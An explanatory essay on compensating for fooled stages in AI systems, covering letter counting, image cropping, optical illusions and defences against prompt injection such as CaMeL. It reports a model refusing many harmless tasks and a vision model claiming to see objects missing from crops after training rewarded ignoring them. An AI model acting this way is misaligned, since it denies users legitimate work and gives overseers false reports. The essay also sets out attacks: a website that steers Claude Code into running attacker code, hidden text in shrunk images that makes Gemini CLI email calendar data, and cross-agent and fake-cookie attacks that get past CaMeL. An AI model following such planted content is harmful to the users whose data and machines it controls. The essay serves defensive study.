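Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can run commands on a user's computer. It used to ask for the user's approval as it worked, but in Auto Mode, which became the default in mid-August 2026, a safety classifier replaces those requests. Boris Cherny of Anthropic wrote that three layers of defence could reduce indirect prompt injection to approximately zero, even for unfamiliar attacks. The layers were the model's own training, probes that check its inputs, and a classifier that judges the intent of its actions. Anthropic had commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack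 succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in Auto Mode.

Even with no successful attacks in 720 runs, the true success rate could be as high as 0.4% (the upper limit at 95% confidence) if the runs were independent. But ten runs of the same scenario are unlikely to be independent. If they tend to turn out the same way, the test is closer to 72 observations, and the upper limit is about 4%. Both limits also assume that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test, but attackers have good reason to try different ones.

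In late August, the security researcher wunderwuzzi (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that an attacker's code ran on the user's computer in 60% to 80% of attempts, when the user had only asked Claude to summarise a website. The sample was small, so the exact rate is uncertain, but even a few successes show that the risk wasn't zero.

The attack worked without telling Claude to do anything harmful. The site offered encoded records and a program for decoding them. Claude correctly refused to run the unfamiliar program and wrote its own instead, but the attacker had prepared the surrounding files so that Claude's program would also run the attacker's code. wunderwuzzi explains that such an attack makes a dangerous course of action look like the best way to finish the task.

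Claude's mistake was to trust its own code in a folder that someone else had filled. It was suspicious enough to reject the program that looked dangerous, and the attack didn't depend on Claude mistaking the website for the user. Training a model to recognise and ignore commands in outside text would not directly prevent this failure, because there was no command to ignore. Better programming skills might, if the model used them to check what its code would load.

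Anthropic told the press that Claude Code was working as designed, according to *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026). Wunderwuzzi advises running the agent in an isolated environment and monitoring what it does, and not treating Auto Mode as a substitute for either.

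## Can a system act correctly while one of its stages is still fooled?

Isolating an agent limits the damage an attack can do without making the agent any harder to fool. Similarly, a person can use a ruler to compensate for the Müller-Lyer illusion while still seeing it. This works only if the person is suspicious enough to check the lines and has another way to find their length that does not share the flaw. Asking a friend to look would not help, because the friend sees the same illusion.

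### Counting letters from word pieces

Before a language model processes any text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into pieces of words called tokens and replaces each one with an ID number, so the model doesn't receive the letters themselves. The tokeniser follows fixed rules, and nothing the model knows or infers can change its output. It is therefore clearly an encapsulated stage, although its output omits the letters instead of giving false information about them.

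Early models often miscounted letters. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) asked GPT-4o how many times "r" appears in each of 7,790 English words, and the model was frequently wrong. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that several open models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models in that study mostly gave the same answer, typically "1", whatever the word.

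But a model can work out the letters from the tokens. Suppose a tokeniser splits "strawberry" into "straw" and "berry". The first piece contains one "r" and the second contains two, so the word contains three. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proves that adding the counts this way works whenever the pieces join to spell the word. Because the vocabulary is finite, a model could in principle store the letter counts of every token.

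A model can also write the word out letter by letter, which usually gives each letter its own token, and then count the letters. But models have to learn to spell. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) studied models with about 7 billion parameters because those with around 3 billion couldn't spell tokens accurately enough.

A correct answer about "strawberry" doesn't show that a model can do any of this, because the model may have memorised "three", just as it could recite that the Müller-Lyer lines are equal. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) presents evidence that developers had trained recent models on the question. It also reports that in November 2025 the leading models answered it correctly but still failed on slight variations, such as a misspelling with an extra "r".

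*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test of eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. One task was to count all the letters in a word or a random string. With four examples in the prompt, accuracy in the Qwen3.5 family rose from 69.8% at 2 billion parameters to 88.0% at 9 billion and 95.8% at 27 billion, even though the larger models also received only word pieces.

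Most of the remaining errors were in words split into many tokens. Without written reasoning, models counted correctly for 97.7% of English words that formed a single token, but only 46.2% of those that formed six or more. With reasoning, the figures were 100% and 75%, although the models tested with and without reasoning were partly different. Gemma4-31B counted 11 letters instead of 10 in "undeclared", which its tokeniser splits into "unde", "cl" and "ared" (4 + 2 + 4 letters).

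Words with more tokens are also longer, so length may explain part of this decline. *CharBench* (2025) found that accuracy at counting a particular letter depended more on how often it occurred than on how the tokeniser split the word. Larni and colleagues' random strings are better evidence that tokenisation matters. The strings were as long as the English words, but the tokenisers split them into smaller pieces, averaging 1.9 letters instead of 3.2. Across all the tasks, models did significantly better on random text in 23 comparisons and on English in two. The other 172 comparisons showed no significant difference, so tokenisation is probably only part of the problem.

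Reasoning did not always help either. It raised Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy at recognising palindromes from 91.9% to 95.5% when the model was given no examples, but lowered it from 95.2% to 88.6% when the model was given four.

Running code is more reliable because a program works directly on characters. If the model copies the word correctly into a one-line program, the count is exact however the tokeniser splits the word. Larni and colleagues recommend ordinary code for their two hardest tasks. One was to extract the text between two character positions in a long document, and the best model succeeded 6.75% of the time. Using code can still fail if the model doesn't run the program when it needs to, or if it corrects an unusual spelling while copying it.

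### Taking a second look at an image

Some vision-language models can crop and enlarge part of a picture before answering, which gives the encoder more detail about a small object. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested six such models on V\*, a set of questions about small details in large photographs. They then repeated the test, replacing every crop the model requested with a random part of the same picture.

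| Model | Accuracy without cropping | With cropping | With random crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% |

DeepEyes cropped images to check them, but the crops made no difference to its accuracy. To compensate for a fooled stage, a system must therefore also use the results of its checks.

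The Qwen models and Mini-o3 did use their crops, which made them vulnerable to bad ones. They often detected that a crop didn't show what they had requested, but they kept requesting more, and Qwen3-VL-8B reached its limit in 59% of cases. Accuracy stayed well below normal even when the researchers made the models answer at the limit. Qwen3-VL-8B could answer 84% of the questions from the whole picture, so it would have been much more accurate if it had gone back to that.

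*Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined what models said about the images they had cropped. DeepEyes claimed to see the target object in 98.8% of crops that did not contain it. Another model, CodeV, denied seeing the object in 87.9% of crops that contained it.

The researchers suspected that training caused this, because a model could answer many training questions without zooming in and so earn its reward while ignoring the crop. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions that it answered more accurately when it saw the right crop, and updated the set of questions as the model improved. The resulting model correctly recognised whether the object was in the crop 94.5% of the time. It was 90.1% accurate on V\*, compared with 78.5% for the original model. So models can learn to use a check properly, but giving them the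 tool isn't enough.

When a model crops an image to look more closely, the crop goes back through the same encoder, like a second glance at the Müller-Lyer lines. *Self-Evolving Code-with-Image Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes cropping from writing a program that computes the answer from the pixels. Such a program could count the pixels along each line, as a person would use a ruler. The model would still have to tell the program which pixels belong to the lines, so its vision could introduce an error there.

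A system also has to decide to measure. When Google gave Gemini 3 Flash tools for inspecting images with code, 9to5Google reported that the model could zoom in unprompted but still needed an explicit prompt to rotate an image or do visual arithmetic. Even after measuring, a system may still give the wrong answer. Gemini often drew a straight line beside a curved one and still classified the curved line as straight.

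### Removing the illusion from the picture

A developer can change the picture before the model sees it, instead of giving the model a ruler. Zha, Wang and colleagues did this in *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* (2026), for a competition with 630 images. Some were classic illusions, and others were versions in which the usual answer was wrong.

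For the Ebbinghaus illusion, their software removed the surrounding circles, flipped the left half of the picture and laid it over the right half. Central circles of equal size matched, and unequal ones left a visible ring. For lines that seemed to bend, the software added a straight grid. These changes made the comparison easier, but the model still gave the final answer.

The competition score averaged accuracy on the two kinds of image, so a system that always gave the same answer would get 50%.

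| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Simple preprocessing and a simple prompt | 56.7% |
| Reference lines and highlighted targets added | 73.1% |
| Illusion-specific prompts and voting added | 90.5% |

The final system used Claude Opus 4.6 and took the majority answer from five attempts. Zha and colleagues developed earlier versions with a different model and don't specify which model produced the first two scores, so some of the improvement may come from a better model. The final system was right on 98.6% of the classic illusions but only 82.4% of the altered ones, which suggests that it still tended to give the textbook answer. For the Müller-Lyer lines, the researchers didn't alter the picture and told the model to answer "equal" unless the difference was dramatic.

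In this system, words in the question, such as "length" or "parallel", determined what the software did to the picture, so it didn't need to detect a possible illusion. That worked in a competition with seven kinds of illusion and standard questions. This compensation is narrow because people had already identified each fault and chosen a remedy. For an unfamiliar illusion, the software would make only general changes, such as increasing the contrast and adding a reference grid.

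### Text that appears when an image shrinks

Many AI services shrink large images before passing them to a model. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes images that look harmless at full size but reveal written commands once shrunk. In one demonstration, a user gave such an image to Google's Gemini command-line tool, and the hidden text made the tool email the user's calendar data to an attacker. The tool's settings let it do this without asking for confirmation. The technique also worked on Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant and other services.

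In this attack, the model reads the image correctly, because the smaller version does contain the text. The fault lies in ordinary software that runs before the model and that the model doesn't control. A better encoder might even make the attack more effective by reading the text more accurately. The model could still refuse the command, but examining the image it received more closely wouldn't reveal that the user had seen a different one.

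*On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) traces the fault to scaling methods that do not treat all pixels equally. For example, if a method keeps one pixel in 16, about 6% of the original pixels determine the entire smaller image. The study suggests area scaling, which uses every pixel, so an attacker would have to change much more of the original. This would repair the faulty stage without changing the model.

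Trail of Bits doesn't think that choosing a less vulnerable method of shrinking images is a robust defence, and recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them. If a service must shrink images, it should show the user exactly what the model will receive, so that a user who looks has a chance to catch the error. Google's Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-sized image instead. Trail of Bits's strongest recommendation is to require the user's explicit confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) extends this kind of attack to agents that browse the web.

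### Making the plan before reading the data

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025 as a defence against prompt injection that doesn't depend on a model recognising the attack. Designs such as ASIDE separate instructions from data inside the network, but CaMeL does it with two models and ordinary software. One model, the planner, sees the user's request but never the untrusted data. It writes a program for the whole task. If the user asks for a summary of some meeting notes to go to Priya, the program might have three steps:

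1. Fetch the meeting notes.
2. Get the second model to summarise them.
3. Email the summary to Priya.

The second model reads the notes but can't use any tools. If the notes contain a command to email them to a stranger, the second model may be completely fooled, but the program has no step that does this. The attacker can spoil the summary without changing what the system does next.

Some steps have to use untrusted information, such as an email address found in the notes. The interpreter, the software that runs the program, therefore records where each value came from so that it can enforce rules such as never sending private data to someone who isn't authorised to read it.

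*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to several others. The tests used an adapted version of AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks with commands planted in the data. They included no extra rules about where data could go, so the results measure only the effect of separating the plan from the data. The table shows how often attacks succeeded and how often the systems completed tasks when there was no attack.

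| Model | Attacks, no CaMeL | Attacks, CaMeL | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | Tasks completed, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 91.1% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% |

(Fable 5 refused many harmless tasks, so its completion rates cover only the 45 tasks it didn't refuse.)

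CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, but every model completed fewer tasks, mainly because the planner had to write the program before seeing any data. If a file shows that the task needs another step, an ordinary agent can add it, but CaMeL can follow only the paths already in the program.

The defence tended to reduce task completion less for more capable models, presumably because they anticipate more of what might happen. On a second set of tasks, about industrial equipment, GPT-5.5's completion rate fell from 87.5% to 82.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's fell from 64.3% to 20.5%. There were exceptions, such as Fable 5, which dropped from 88.4% to 67.0%, a larger loss than GPT-4.1's. Still, greater capability seems to reduce the loss in task completion, even though the defence doesn't rely on the model becoming harder to fool.

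CaMeL had a substantial downside and no measurable benefit for GPT-5.5, because none of the attacks worked on the model even without it. But these attacks were fixed, and Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that adaptive attacks in a large competition exposed weaknesses in every leading model tested.

### When the attacker targets the check

If a system checks only when something looks suspicious, an attacker will try not to arouse suspicion, as with the website that hijacked Claude Code. CaMeL avoids this problem by keeping untrusted data away from the planner whether or not anything looks wrong. But this also restricts the system when there is no attack.

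An attacker can also try to get around the separation. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, every attack that beat CaMeL passed from one agent to another. One agent copied text from a web page into its instructions to a second agent, whose planner treated the text as if it came from the user. The researchers then had agents send such text through a separate channel that the planner couldn't read. This stopped all the remaining attacks, but most models completed even fewer tasks. GPT-4.1's completion rate fell from 38.1% to 24.7%.

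Other researchers found that the interpreter itself sometimes treats a value as trusted even though untrusted data influenced it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that the programs are written in a form of Python, which has features that make it hard to verify in advance where information can flow. These are ordinary software faults that developers can look for and fix, but until they do, the guarantee is weaker in practice than in theory.

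Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues had the planner write a program with branches for whatever might appear, such as a cookie notice. A second model looked at the screen, and its reports determined which branch the program followed. The programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 looking at the screen, the system kept 57% of the model's normal performance when given five attempts at each task and 28% when given one.

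A planted command still couldn't add a step to the program, but an attacker could fool the second model into choosing the wrong branch. In one attack, an advertisement contained a fake cookie notice. The program already had a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's website.

Foerster and colleagues tried two checks, one of which compared the screen with the web page's underlying code. This check caught the fake notice in some advertisements because the code labelled them as advertising. In others, the attacker could change part of the code as well as the picture, so the code was not an independent source.

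The other check used a different vision-language model to verify the first model's report. Foerster and colleagues altered the pixels of an advertisement so that the first model gave a plausible report. The second model accepted it, even though the researchers had set the check to raise many false alarms. The design without this check used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, and the check raised that to 6.57 times.

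How much a second model helps depends on how often both models make the same mistake:

P(both fooled) = P(first fooled) × P(second fooled, given that the first is)

Suppose a second model checks the first, and 10% of attacked pictures fool each model. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of the pictures fool both. But if 80% of the pictures that fool the first also fool the second, 8% fool both, and the check prevents only a fifth of the first model's errors. Pictures made to fool one network often fool others, and an attacker who knows about the second model can design a picture to fool both.

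Some answers are easier to check without a vision model than others. A program can measure a line or count letters directly, so fooling the model doesn't change the program's result. No such simple program can decide whether a photograph shows a cat, so the obvious check is another vision model, which may well share the first one's flaw.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes limits that hold even when the screen is misread. Before the agent starts, the system sets which websites and tools each branch may use. A fake cookie notice could still fool the second model, but clicking it couldn't take the agent to a website outside that branch's list. If the task requires a security-critical value that no trusted source can supply, such as an account number, the system asks the user for it. This works as an independent check only if the user gets the value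 from somewhere the attacker doesn't control.
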